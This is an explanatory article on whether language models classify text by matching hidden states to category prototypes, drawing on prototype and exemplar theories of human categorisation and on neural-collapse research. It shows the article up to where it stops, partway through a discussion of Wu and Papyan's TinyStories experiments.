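# Do language models classify by matching inputs to category prototypes?

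## What would it mean for a language model to classify by nearest prototype?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. It can also serve as a classifier. For example, a user can paste in a film review, ask whether it is positive or negative, and get one of the two words back. The model has no special part for sorting reviews and produces the word "positive" the same way it produces any other word.

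How a language model gets from a review to a label is an open question, and one proposed answer draws on the psychology of concepts. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) summarises prototype theory as the view that people represent a concept by an abstract prototype, a set of characteristic features, and judge whether an item belongs to the concept by its similarity to that prototype. A language model might similarly hold one list of numbers that summarises positive reviews and another that summarises negative reviews, compare each new review with both, and output the label of the closer one. It is easy to confirm this proposal by mistake, because researchers may be able to sort a model's internal states with their own nearest-prototype rule even if the model arrives at its labels in some other way.

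### From a film review to a label

Suppose a prompt gives the review "The plot drags, but the two leads are wonderful" and continues with "The sentiment of this review, positive or negative, is:". We can classify the review by comparing the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative" as the next word and choosing the more probable one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a prompt much like this one in *Speech and Language Processing* to show how next-word prediction can classify text.

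The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to these vectors. Components called attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions in the text and add it to the vector at the current position. A feedforward block then uses that vector to compute another, which it adds to the first.

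The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, each hidden state has 16,384 numbers, and there are 126 layers. Information flows only forwards along the text, so the hidden state at the final colon can depend on the whole review, but the one at "plot" can't depend on the later word "wonderful". The model predicts the next token from the last hidden state, h, which is the output of the last layer at that colon.

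The output layer holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. For a token that serves as a label, such as "positive", this is the label vector, which the technical literature also calls an unembedding vector. Multiplying h and the label vector entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, the logit, which is the raw score of that token. Writing w₊ and w₋ for the two label vectors:

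logit of "positive" = h · w₊

logit of "negative" = h · w₋

Some models also add a bias, a fixed number for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits of all tokens into probabilities that sum to one. It keeps their order, so the label with the higher logit is also more probable.

The experimenter usually limits which answers count in the last step. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers choose the label tokens by hand, compare only their logits and take the highest. The model may have given more probability to "mixed", which would be a fair verdict on this review, but the procedure ignores "mixed" because it is not one of the chosen labels. When a label has several tokens, researchers can score the whole sequence, as Gao and Gao (2026) do in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*.

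The prompt above names the labels but contains no solved examples, so this is zero-shot classification. Any notion the model has of a positive review must come from its training. In the other common arrangement, few-shot prompting, the prompt begins with several labeled reviews and ends with the new one. Researchers call the resulting improvement in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Only the prompt and the hidden states differ.

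When the prompt includes examples, the labels no longer need to mean anything. Gao and Gao study prompts in which "foo" follows pleasant sentences and "bar" follows unpleasant ones. The model cannot have memorised that pairing, so it has to pick it up from the examples. In the zero-shot case, a prototype would have to be a summary of the category that is already in the weights or that arises when the model processes the category's name. With examples, the model could also build a summary from them, or match the new review to individual examples without a summary. When the labels are ordinary words like "positive", the examples and the word's usual meaning can both contribute, and separating their effects takes an experiment designed to do so.

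### The claim and its parts

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Recognition via In-Context Learning*, state the nearest-prototype claim outright for emotion labels. In their account, the model matches its hidden state for a new text against an internal prototype of each emotion, and the closer the match, the more probable the label. Spelled out in full, a claim of this kind has three parts:

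- Each category has one summary vector.
- The model outputs the label of the category whose summary is closest to the hidden state of the new text.
- The comparison with the summaries is what produces that label.

If pₖ is the summary of category k, the model outputs the k whose pₖ is closest to h.

Each part can fail while the others hold. A model might store many individual examples of each category, called exemplars, and compare a new review with all of them. Or it might have a few summaries per category, like the clustering models that psychologists place between prototype and exemplar models. It could also have a single good summary of each category but choose the label in some other way, such as by a fixed preference for one label word. And the chosen label could always match the closest summary without the model comparing anything, because the process that produces the label also happens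 to push hidden states towards the matching summary.

"Closest" also needs a definition. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Ren and colleagues use the dot product, which grows with both the vectors' lengths and their agreement in direction. Cosine similarity, another common choice, depends only on direction. These three measures can rank the same categories differently, so a prediction about the nearest prototype is definite only once the researcher has chosen a measure.

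### Four candidates for the category vector

The summary vector in the claim could be any of several quite different objects, and the term "category representation" does not always refer to the same one across papers.

One candidate for the prototype is the label vector. It is part of the model's weights, so it stays the same whatever the prompt, and the architecture uses it in every prediction. Whether scoring with label vectors is equivalent to choosing the nearest one depends on the algebra of the output layer.

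A class centre, by contrast, is computed by researchers. They run many reviews with known labels through the model, collect the last hidden states, and average those of the positive reviews to get one vector and those of the negative reviews to get another. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* computes centres this way from 16 labelled examples per class, then applies the nearest-centre rule, which gives each new text the label of the closest centre. The paper proposes this rule as a better way to get labels from the hidden states than using the model's own output, not as a description of how the model gets its labels. A class centre also depends on the texts averaged, the prompt around them, and the layer and position the researchers chose. Researchers can compute it whether or not the model stores such an average.

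Another candidate for the prototype is the category-name vector, the model's representation of the word for the category. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. The study computes the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for, say, "robin" and "bird". In one version both vectors come straight from the input table, before any layer has acted. In another they come from a deeper layer, with both words in the same surrounding sentence. The study also measures how far items lie from the centre of their cluster, which compares them with an average of members rather than with the category's name. These two comparisons can give different results. The word "positive" also appears in writing about blood tests and electric charge, and its vector may reflect those uses,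 whereas an average over positive film reviews would not. In many models, a single table serves for both input and output, so the input vector of a one-token label is also its label vector, though the name's vector at a deeper layer is different.

Finally, the model might build a summary vector from the examples in the prompt. This vector would exist only while the model processes that prompt, and different examples would give a different vector. Gao and Gao cite earlier work on "task vectors" and "function vectors", which are compact descriptions of the demonstrated task that a few attention heads carry to the new item. These vectors are built from examples, but they summarize the whole task, while the nearest-prototype claim requires a separate summary for each category.

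Some constructions fall between a category-name vector and a class centre. Ren and colleagues take texts that express a given emotion and show each one to the model twice, once with an instruction to read it from the perspective of that emotion and once with an instruction that names a random emotion. They subtract one hidden state from the other, which should cancel what the two prompts share, and extract the main direction along which the differences vary. The result depends on both the emotion's name and the texts that express it.

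The choice of prototype can change the classification, as an invented example shows. Suppose hidden states have just two numbers, and a review has h = (2, 1). If the label vectors are w₊ = (1, 0) and w₋ = (0, 1), the logits are 2 and 1, and the model outputs "positive". Now suppose the class centres are (5, 1) for positive reviews and (1, 2) for negative ones. The review is at distance 3 from the positive centre and about 1.4 from the negative centre, so the nearest-centre rule gives "negative". A finding about one candidate prototype therefore does not carry over to another without further argument. For example, "robin" may lie far from "bird" but close to the average of all the birds.

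### Readable, predictive, causal

Even with the vector fixed, "the model uses prototypes" can mean three things of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that the category is readable, meaning that a nearest-centre rule applied to the hidden states recovers the correct label. Such a rule is a simple probe, a classifier that researchers fit to hidden states to find out what information they contain. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a model's internal states represent a property. One is that the states carry information about the property, and a probe that does well on texts outside its training set is enough to show this. If the probe outputs probabilities, its average error (cross-entropy, in bits) also gives a lower bound on the amount of information. With two equally common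 labels, the label contains one bit of information, so a probe with an average error of 0.3 bits shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.7 bits about it.

The limitation is that a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output. In the invented case above, adding the same amount to both numbers in h raises both logits equally, so the choice doesn't change, but it can move h from one class centre towards the other. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) calls such information "present but not used".

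A stronger claim is that the rule predicts the model's own choices, including the wrong ones. Accuracy alone cannot show this. Suppose a model and a nearest-centre rule each label 80 of 100 reviews correctly as positive or negative. If they mislabel the same 20 reviews, they agree on all 100, but if they have no mistakes in common, they agree on only 60. A rule that labelled all 100 correctly would fail to predict any of the model's errors. The informative reviews are therefore those the model mislabels and those on which rival rules disagree. Almost any rule, including a prototype or exemplar rule, would label an obvious rave as positive, so such reviews do little to distinguish between rules.

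Harding's criteria also require that a state be capable of misrepresenting the property, so that the account can explain failures as well as successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The dispute is about what should count as a representation. Whichever side is right, testing whether a nearest-centre rule describes a model's behaviour requires looking at the model's errors.

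The strongest claim is the causal one, that the model computes the comparison and gets the label from it. Harding's remaining criterion, use, suggests the right kind of test. Researchers reduce the information that a hidden state carries about the property, leave everything else in it unchanged, and see whether performance drops. The first step is hard because nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the information, so an edit that hides it from one probe may leave the model unaffected. The second is hard because the hidden state for a review also carries its topic, its grammar and much else, so a careless edit can change the label for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

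Good causal experiments therefore rely on controls. Gao and Gao build pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place, copy internal states from one prompt into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. As a control, they swap in a different sentence of the same category, which should not change the answer. When they disable a set of attention heads, they also disable random heads from the same layers for comparison. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that inspecting a probe's weights cannot replace an intervention. It breaks a probe into smaller features and compares the effects of deleting features that matter to both the probe and the model's behaviour, features that matter only to the probe, and random features. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses separate scores for how accurately a relation can be decoded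 and how well the same directions control the model's word predictions.

Changing the review's hidden state, h, is not quite enough to show that a model uses prototypes. If researchers push h towards the negative centre and the label flips, the model may be comparing distances, or it may only be checking which side of a boundary h falls on. In a more telling test, researchers leave h alone, change the summary, and check whether labels shift as the new distances require. They would edit the weights if the summary is a label vector, or the internal states that carry it if it is built from examples. A class centre exists only in the researchers' calculations, so they would first have to find something inside the model that does its job. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes models with prototypes built into the step that makes the prediction. A standard language model has no component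 designed for this purpose, so the causal claim has to rest on experiments.

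## What does prototype theory say about human categories?

Prototype theory grew out of doubts about the older, classical view that every category has a definition. A definition is a list of conditions that every member meets, and anything that meets them all is a member. A triangle, for example, is a closed flat figure with three straight sides. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the classical view to Plato and Aristotle. The view still shaped psychology experiments in the 1950s, when researchers made up categories such as "all red triangles" and measured how quickly people found the rule. Under the classical view, membership is all-or-nothing, so a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is.

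The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that some everyday categories, such as games, seem to have no such conditions. Their members instead share what he called a family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, illustrate this with four items, AB, BC, CD and DE, in which each letter stands for a part. Each item shares a part with at least one other, but no part is common to all four.

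Prototype theory keeps one assumption of the classical view, that people represent a concept by a summary of the whole class. Smith and Medin (1981) list this as the classical view's first assumption. Under this assumption, the concept "bird" contains no separate descriptions of robins, chickens or a pet canary. Prototype theory replaces the classical view's conditions for membership with similarity to the summary, which comes in degrees. Exemplar theory does without a summary.

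### An average that nobody had seen

In a classic experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele took a few arrangements of dots, such as a triangle, and made distorted versions by moving each dot at random. People learned to sort the distorted patterns into categories, one for each original arrangement, without seeing the originals. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they then classified the originals more accurately than new distortions, and only slightly less accurately than the distortions they had practised on.

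The usual argument for a stored prototype is that random movements tend to cancel out, so the average of many distortions is close to the original. Someone who had averaged the training patterns would therefore have something like the original in memory and would find the original easy to classify.

Two details in the original abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces, complicate this account. People who had learned more varied patterns were better at classifying highly distorted new ones. Distance from the average can't explain this by itself, because an average contains no information about how much the patterns varied. Posner and Keele also could not tell whether people extracted the summary during training or only when the original pattern first appeared in the test. In the second case, people might have stored only the training patterns.

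### Better and worse examples

Experimenters drew the originals for the dot patterns, but categories such as birds and furniture weren't made from a template, so the psychologist Eleanor Rosch started from people's judgements of which members are good examples. In *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories*, Rosch (1973) argued that members of a category differ in how closely they resemble its best examples. She had people rate how good an example each of six items was in each of eight categories. People verified sentences such as "A robin is a bird" faster when the item was rated a better example.

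In a larger study, *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) had 209 students rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, vehicles and furniture. The scale ran from 1, a very good example of the category, to 7, a very poor example or not a member at all. Rosch's instructions described a retriever as a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese as less so, regardless of which breed one would rather own. Average ratings from two random halves of the students correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. Ratings from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or higher.

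Typicality also affects tasks in which people aren't asked to judge it. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch (1978) reports that when people list the members of a category, they tend to name the typical ones first. In a sentence about twenty birds twittering on the telephone wires, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ridiculous. To rule out the possibility that typical members are simply the ones people meet most often, Rosch and colleagues taught people artificial categories in which every item appeared equally often. People were still faster to verify that the more central items belonged to their category.

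Rosch and Mervis asked where these differences come from. They took 20 items from each of six categories and gave 400 students 90 seconds per item to write down its attributes. They then scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance is the sum of its attributes' scores. Suppose a category contains only a robin, a sparrow and a penguin. All three have feathers, the robin and sparrow also fly and sing, and the penguin also swims. "Feathers" scores 3, "flies" and "sings" score 2 each, and "swims" scores 1. The robin's family resemblance is 7 and the penguin's is 4.

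For the six real categories Rosch and Mervis studied, family resemblance closely matched typicality ratings, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Hardly any attributes could have defined a category. Four of the categories had a single attribute common to all 20 items, and the other two had none. But the most typical members had a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2. Rosch and Mervis suggest that this overlap makes definitions seem more plausible than they are, because people who hear a category's name think of its best examples.

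They also describe a study in which people rated how similar pairs of items were. A scaling procedure turned these ratings into a map with similar items close together. Items with high family resemblance tended to lie near the middle, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95 across five categories. The middle of the map is a human parallel to the class centre, although researchers constructed the map from people's ratings.

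### Where a category stops

An item can be a poor example of a category and still clearly belong to it, so typicality ratings don't settle whether categories have sharp boundaries. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students directly whether items belonged to categories. The students answered yes or no for the same 540 item-category pairs in each of two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. For items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions.

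Similarity to a prototype can explain this if people say yes whenever the similarity is above some threshold. Suppose the similarity they perceive varies a little from day to day. That variation can change the answer for bookends, which are near the threshold, but not for a chair, which is far above it, or a cucumber, which is far below it. This account also predicts that more typical items get more yes answers. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, checked this on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found a strong threshold curve with some systematic deviations. Further data suggested that some of the deviations came from the typicality ratings, which unfamiliarity and irrelevant associations had also influenced.

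Experts don't always agree on definitions, which weakens one possible defence of the classical view, that furniture has a definition and the students just didn't know it. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that when an astronomical organisation proposed a definition of "planet", a number of astronomers refused to use it, complaining that it might exclude Neptune.

### What Rosch did not claim

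One possible explanation of these experiments is that people store an average of each category. In 1972, Stephen Reed tested a model of this kind using artificial faces. In this model, a category's prototype is the mean of each attribute over its faces, and people assign a new face to the category with the closest prototype, as in the nearest-centre rule.

Rosch calls talk of a prototype "simply a convenient grammatical fiction", because psychologists measure people's judgments of how typical various items are. Only some artificial categories have a single prototype, which an experimenter built into them. She writes that anyone who speaks of a single entity as the prototype of a natural category either misunderstands the data or assumes a theory of mental representation without saying so.

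In her view, the findings rule out any theory that predicts people verify good and bad examples equally fast, and a bare list of necessary and sufficient conditions probably can't account for the data. But the findings are consistent with many other theories, including one in which people store a set of exemplars and match new items against them. The most typical member of a category also isn't always the average one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people judge robins to be very typical birds, even though robins are hardly average.

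### Similarity to the mean or to every member

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed an exemplar theory as an alternative to prototype theory. In their theory, a new item reminds people of similar items stored in memory, and they classify it using only what they know about those items. In 1986, Robert Nosofsky generalised the theory into a model that places items in a space and calculates their similarity from the distances between them.

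Both kinds of theory can use the same measure of similarity. If two items are a distance d apart, their similarity is exp(−c d), where c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With c = 1, similarity is 1 at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance 1 and less than 0.01 at distance 5. The two theories differ in what they compare a new item x with:

prototype similarity of x to category A = exp(−c × distance from x to the mean of A)

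exemplar similarity of x to category A = the sum of exp(−c × distance from x to a), over every stored member a of A

In the simplest versions of both, the probability of answering A is A's similarity divided by the total similarity to all the categories.

These formulas can disagree. Suppose items lie on a line, category A has members at 0 and 10, and category B has members at 6 and 8. The means are 5 and 7. A new item at 5.5 is 0.5 from A's mean and 1.5 from B's, so with c = 1 the prototype formula gives A a probability of 73%. The exemplar formula gives B a probability of about 98%, because both of A's members are far from the item and one of B's is very close. The summed similarity is about 0.015 to A and 0.69 to B. A smaller c brings the exemplar formula's probabilities closer together, but B remains more likely, at 59% with c = 0.1.

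The two formulas give different answers because no member of category A is near the category's mean. If A's members were at 4.8 and 5.2, the mean would still be 5, but the summed similarities would be 1.24 to A and 0.69 to B, and both formulas would choose A. Categories with tightly grouped members are therefore a poor test of which formula people use.

Whether the two theories differ also depends on how similarity is measured. If similarity is a dot product instead of an exponential, an item's total similarity to all the members equals its similarity to their mean times the number of members, so the two theories always make the same choice between categories of equal size. A family resemblance score can likewise be calculated by comparing an item with every member. The robin's score of 7 is also the number of attributes it shares with itself (3), the sparrow (3) and the penguin (1). The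 high correlations in Rosch and Mervis's data therefore fit a summary of the category's attributes and a comparison with every member equally well.

The exponential makes close matches count for more. When the distance d between two items is the sum of their differences on each feature, exp(−d) is a product with one factor per feature. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* notes that this yields Medin and Schaffer's earlier rule, under which two items are very similar only if they are similar on every feature. Suppose each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.2. An item that differs from each of two stored members on two features has a summed similarity of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. An item that differs from one member on one feature and from the other on three has 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. Both items have four mismatches in total, so counting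 mismatches alone would not distinguish them. Medin and Schaffer tested predictions of this sort in four experiments, and the results favoured the exemplar theory.

Exemplar theory can also explain why people do well on a prototype they have never seen. Suppose a category has stored members at 0 and 2 on a line, and c = 1. The summed similarity is 1.14 for the old item at 0, 0.74 for the unseen midpoint at 1, and 0.42 for a new item at 3. Posner and Keele found the same order, with practised patterns first, then the unseen original, then new distortions. The midpoint does well because it is fairly close to everything in memory, even though nobody has computed or stored an average.

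### The dispute over which formula fits people

Researchers compare the theories by fitting both formulas to the same people's answers and seeing which leaves less error. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda argued in 1998 that earlier comparisons had been biased against prototype theory. Most had used overlapping categories of about four items each. People can easily memorise four items, and an average is not much use for telling overlapping categories apart. Most studies had also measured performance only at the end of training.

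Smith and Minda therefore fitted the formulas at successive stages of learning. For small, poorly separated categories, the exemplar formula fit better even early on. For larger, better separated ones, the prototype formula fit much better at first, but its advantage slowly disappeared. They concluded that people can begin with a summary of each category and come to rely on individual members as they learn them.

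Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that the comparison did not separate what people store from how they choose. In the simplest exemplar model, a category with two thirds of the total similarity gets two thirds of the answers. People may instead pick the more similar category nearly every time. A model can allow for this by raising each category's summed similarity to a power before calculating each category's share. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.3, the first category gets 67% of the answers without this step and 89% with a power of 3. With this step added, the exemplar model accounted for Smith and Minda's results and predicted people's answers to new items better than the prototype models did.

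In the same year, Smith and Minda returned to dot patterns. The training patterns surround the original pattern, the prototype, but none is very close to it. A test pattern can therefore be much closer to the prototype than another is without being much closer to any one training pattern. The prototype formula predicts that people will accept test patterns as category members much more often as the patterns get closer to the prototype, while the exemplar formula predicts a gentler rise. Smith and Minda found a steep rise. Zaki and Nosofsky replied in 2007 that people also learn during the test, which in this kind of experiment includes many patterns close to the prototype.

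Neither formula fits better in general. Which one does depends on the size of the categories, how far apart they are, how much practice people have had, and the rule assumed for turning similarity into an answer.

### Odd numbers that seem odder than others

In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) raised a more basic problem for the evidence from typicality. They repeated Rosch's 1973 experiments with fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles, and added categories that do seem to have definitions, including odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures. An odd number is a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, and no odd number meets that condition better than any other.

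People still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. They were also faster to verify that the better examples belonged to the category, just as they were with fruit. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. They said it is not for odd numbers, but still gave them graded ratings. Later studies found similar effects. For example, people judged 400 to be a better even number than 798.

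If a category with a definition produces graded ratings and faster answers for good examples, then the same effects for "bird" can't prove that people represent birds by a prototype. The results also don't show that "bird" has a definition. Similarly, outputs that follow human typicality ratings can't prove that a language model represents categories by prototypes.

Armstrong and colleagues consider reconciling the findings by supposing that a concept has two parts. It has a core that determines what belongs, and a quick procedure for recognising members by how they usually look or how familiar they are. Typicality effects could come from the recognition procedure even when the core is a definition. This is plausible for odd numbers, since anyone who hesitates can check the last digit.

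Some people seem to reason about triangles from a typical example, even though the definition is simple. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a 2013 study by Gary Lupyan found that people are more likely to deny that a triangle is a "real" triangle if it has three unequal sides than if it is equilateral. They are also more likely to insist that the unequal triangle's angles do not add up to 180 degrees.

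### What prototype matching predicts

Since typicality ratings can't settle the matter, a test of prototype matching needs more specific predictions. Combined concepts, categories built around a goal and beliefs about hidden essences bring difficulties of their own, but for simple categories, comparison with one mean per category predicts the following:

- Confidence is graded. With means at 5 and 7 and c = 1, the probability of A is 88% for an item at 5 and 73% for one at 5.5.
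- Errors and changes of mind are most common near the boundary, which in this example is at 6. Small variations in perceived similarity can change the answer there.
- An average that never appeared in training gets a strong response. Strictly, it should get a stronger one than any practised item, because its distance from the prototype is zero. Posner and Keele's participants came close to this but did slightly better on the patterns they had practised.
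- Exceptions cause trouble. A's own member at 10 is closer to B's mean than to A's, so the prototype formula assigns it to B however often the learner has seen it. The exemplar formula gets it right, with a summed similarity of 1.00 to A and 0.15 to B, because the item matches a stored member exactly.

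## Is a model's output layer already a nearest-prototype rule?

A language model's output layer compares dot products, which can be rewritten algebraically as the comparison of distances that a prototype rule makes. Any language model can therefore be described as a prototype matcher, whatever it has learned, so the description isn't evidence about how a particular model classifies.

### From dot products to distances

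Let wₖ be the label vector of label k and bₖ its bias, if the model has biases. Writing |h| for the length of h, the squared distance between the last hidden state and the label vector is

|h − wₖ|² = |h|² − 2 wₖ·h + |wₖ|²

The term |h|² is the same for every label, so it can't affect which label wins. Rearranging and including the bias gives:

the label with the largest wₖ·h + bₖ is the label with the smallest |h − wₖ|² − |wₖ|² − 2bₖ

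The output layer therefore compares squared distances to the label vectors, after subtracting |wₖ|² + 2bₖ from each one. The amount subtracted depends on the label but not on the text. If all the label vectors have the same length and all the biases are equal, this amount is the same for every label, so the model chooses the label with the nearest vector.

If they are unequal, the nearest label vector can lose. Suppose h = (2, 1), the label vectors are w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (3, 3), and there are no biases:

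| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from h | 2 | 5 |
| Head start | 1 | 18 |
| Squared distance minus head start | 1 | −13 |
| Logit | 2 | 9 |

A is closer, but B wins easily because its label vector is so long.

The probabilities have a similar form. Softmax makes each label's probability proportional to exp(wₖ·h + bₖ), which is proportional to exp(−|h − wₖ|²/2) times exp(|wₖ|²/2 + bₖ). The first factor is a similarity that falls with distance, much as in psychologists' prototype models, but it uses the squared distance. The second is a fixed preference for the label. In the example, A is about 4.5 times as similar to h as B is, but the fixed preference for B is almost 5,000 times as strong as the one for A.

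Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that many language models have no biases in the output layer, so a label can have a built-in advantage only through the length of its vector. If "closest" means "has the largest dot product", as in Ren and colleagues' account of emotion labels, the output layer of such a model by definition chooses the closest label vector.

### Why almost any model passes

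Even with ordinary distance, whether a model chooses the nearest label vector can depend on details that have no effect on its behaviour. Adding the same vector to every label vector in the vocabulary adds the same amount to every logit, so the model's choices and probabilities stay the same, but the distances change. In the example, adding (−2, −1.5) moves A to (−1, −1.5) and B to (1, 1.5). The logits become −3.5 and 3.5, so B still leads by 7. But the squared distances are now 15.25 to A and 1.25 to B, so the model's choice, B, is now the nearer label vector instead of the farther one.

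Rescaling has the same effect. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Collapse by Design* that shrinking the label vectors while enlarging the hidden states by the same factor leaves the logits unchanged. If we multiply h by 10 and divide the original label vectors by 10, the logits are still 2 and 9, but B is now the nearer label vector. Its squared distance from the hidden state is about 482, compared with 496 for the other.

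With two labels, we can find prototypes that fit without using the label vectors. The model's choice between A and B depends only on which side of a boundary h falls on. In the original example, with h = (x, y), the boundary is the line 2x + 3y = 0, where the two logits are equal. Any point on B's side and its mirror image on A's side can serve as the prototypes. Every h is closer to the prototype on its own side, so choosing the nearer one reproduces all the model's choices. The points (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5) work, as do (5, 1) and (1, −5) and infinitely many other pairs.

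Adding one coordinate makes any linear output layer an exact nearest-prototype rule, however many labels it has. The coordinate is zero for h and √(M − |wₖ|² − 2bₖ) for each label vector wₖ, where M is large enough that the quantity under the root is never negative. This adds M minus the label's head start to each squared distance, so the label with the highest score always has the nearest vector. With M = 18, the squared distances in the example become 19 for A and 5 for B.

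The claim that a model matches inputs to prototypes is testable only if researchers fix the prototypes without looking at the model's choices. Class centres meet this condition, so researchers can test whether the nearest centre predicts the model's output on new texts. A model can fail this test because the algebra doesn't require any particular relation between its label vectors and the centres.

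### Neural collapse

In some trained classifiers, the label vectors line up with the class centres. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found this in image classifiers and named it neural collapse. They trained 480 networks of three standard types on seven image datasets, with equal numbers of training images in every class. They kept training long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. Training still changes a network at this stage because the loss, the quantity that training reduces, keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

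As training went on, the networks moved towards a state with four properties:

- The hidden states of each class gather at the class centre, so variation within the class almost disappears.
- The class centres, measured from their overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and are as far apart as possible given those constraints.
- The label vectors point in the same directions as the centres, measured from the same average, and differ from them only by a common scale factor.
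- The network chooses the class with the nearest centre.

With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle, and any two are 120 degrees apart when measured from the average of all three. With C classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), so for ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

The fourth property follows from the earlier ones by the same algebra as before. Let μₖ be the centre of class k and μ the average of all the centres. By the third property, wₖ = α(μₖ − μ) for some positive number α. If the biases compensate for the position of μ, the logit of class k is α(μₖ − μ)·(h − μ) plus a constant. The squared distance to its centre is

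|h − μₖ|² = |h − μ|² − 2(μₖ − μ)·(h − μ) + |μₖ − μ|²

The first and last terms on the right are the same for every class, the last because the centres are equally far from μ. The class with the nearest centre therefore gets the largest logit. Papyan and colleagues also proved that the first two properties imply the other two if training has fitted the output layer optimally to the hidden states.

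They tested the fourth property on new images, and the share that the network and the nearest-centre rule classified differently fell towards zero as training progressed. Agreement on the training images would mean little, because once the hidden states have gathered at their class centres, any classifier that makes no errors on those images gives the same answers as the rule.

New images don't always cluster as tightly around the centres as training images do. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a standard image network in which test images don't collapse onto the centres. It also shows several settings where stronger collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance.

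Ordinary training also tends to stop short of full collapse. Koromilas and colleagues attribute this to the freedom to change lengths and biases, which lets a network reduce its loss without improving the angles between classes. They therefore fix the lengths of hidden states and label vectors at 1 and remove the biases. By the identity above, a network with these constraints always chooses the nearest label vector. With two new training losses, their networks scored at least 95% on measures of collapse across four benchmarks. The label vectors of these networks also lie close to the class centres, so it is reasonable to call them prototypes.

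Full collapse would fit the nearest-centre rule perfectly, but it would remove differences in typicality. If every picture of a bird had the same hidden state, a robin would be no closer to the centre of the bird class than a penguin. Graded membership of the kind Rosch measured requires some variation to remain within the class.

### Tens of thousands of unequal classes

Language models are also trained to classify, with tokens as the classes and the preceding text as the input. Wu and Papyan list four conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse, and language modelling meets none of them.

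The largest Llama 3.1 model has too many classes for their centres to all be equally far apart. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other, and in d dimensions at most d + 1 can. The model's hidden states have 16,384 dimensions, but its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, each of which is a class.

The classes should also be the same size, but some tokens are far more common than others. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tokens average 16,000 training examples each, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.

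Similar inputs should belong to the same class, but the same text can be followed by different tokens. More than half of the TinyStories sequences start with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of those. The hidden state after "time" is the same in all of these sequences because the preceding text is identical, so it can't be at the comma's centre in some and at another token's centre in others.

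Finally, training should continue after the model has stopped making errors. Most language models see their training data only a few times, and when the same text has several continuations, training cannot remove all the errors.

The class centre for the token "positive" is the average of the hidden states wherever "positive" comes next, whatever it means there, so it also differs from an average over positive film reviews. Wu and Papyan looked at fifteen words with several meanings, such as "bank" and "spring". In their most heavily trained model, the centres of thirteen of these words were closer than average to the overall mean. We would expect this if contexts for different meanings pull the average in different directions, and it suggests that a single centre may summarise such words poorly.

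### Agreement without alignment

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on TinyStories to find out how much of neural collapse appears anyway. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, and there were 29,233 classes in the TinyStories vocabulary. To test the fourth property, they computed a centre for each token from the training stories and measured how often the token with the nearest centre was the model's top choice on new stories. The comparison includes cases where the model was wrong, so it tests whether the rule predicts the model's behaviour.

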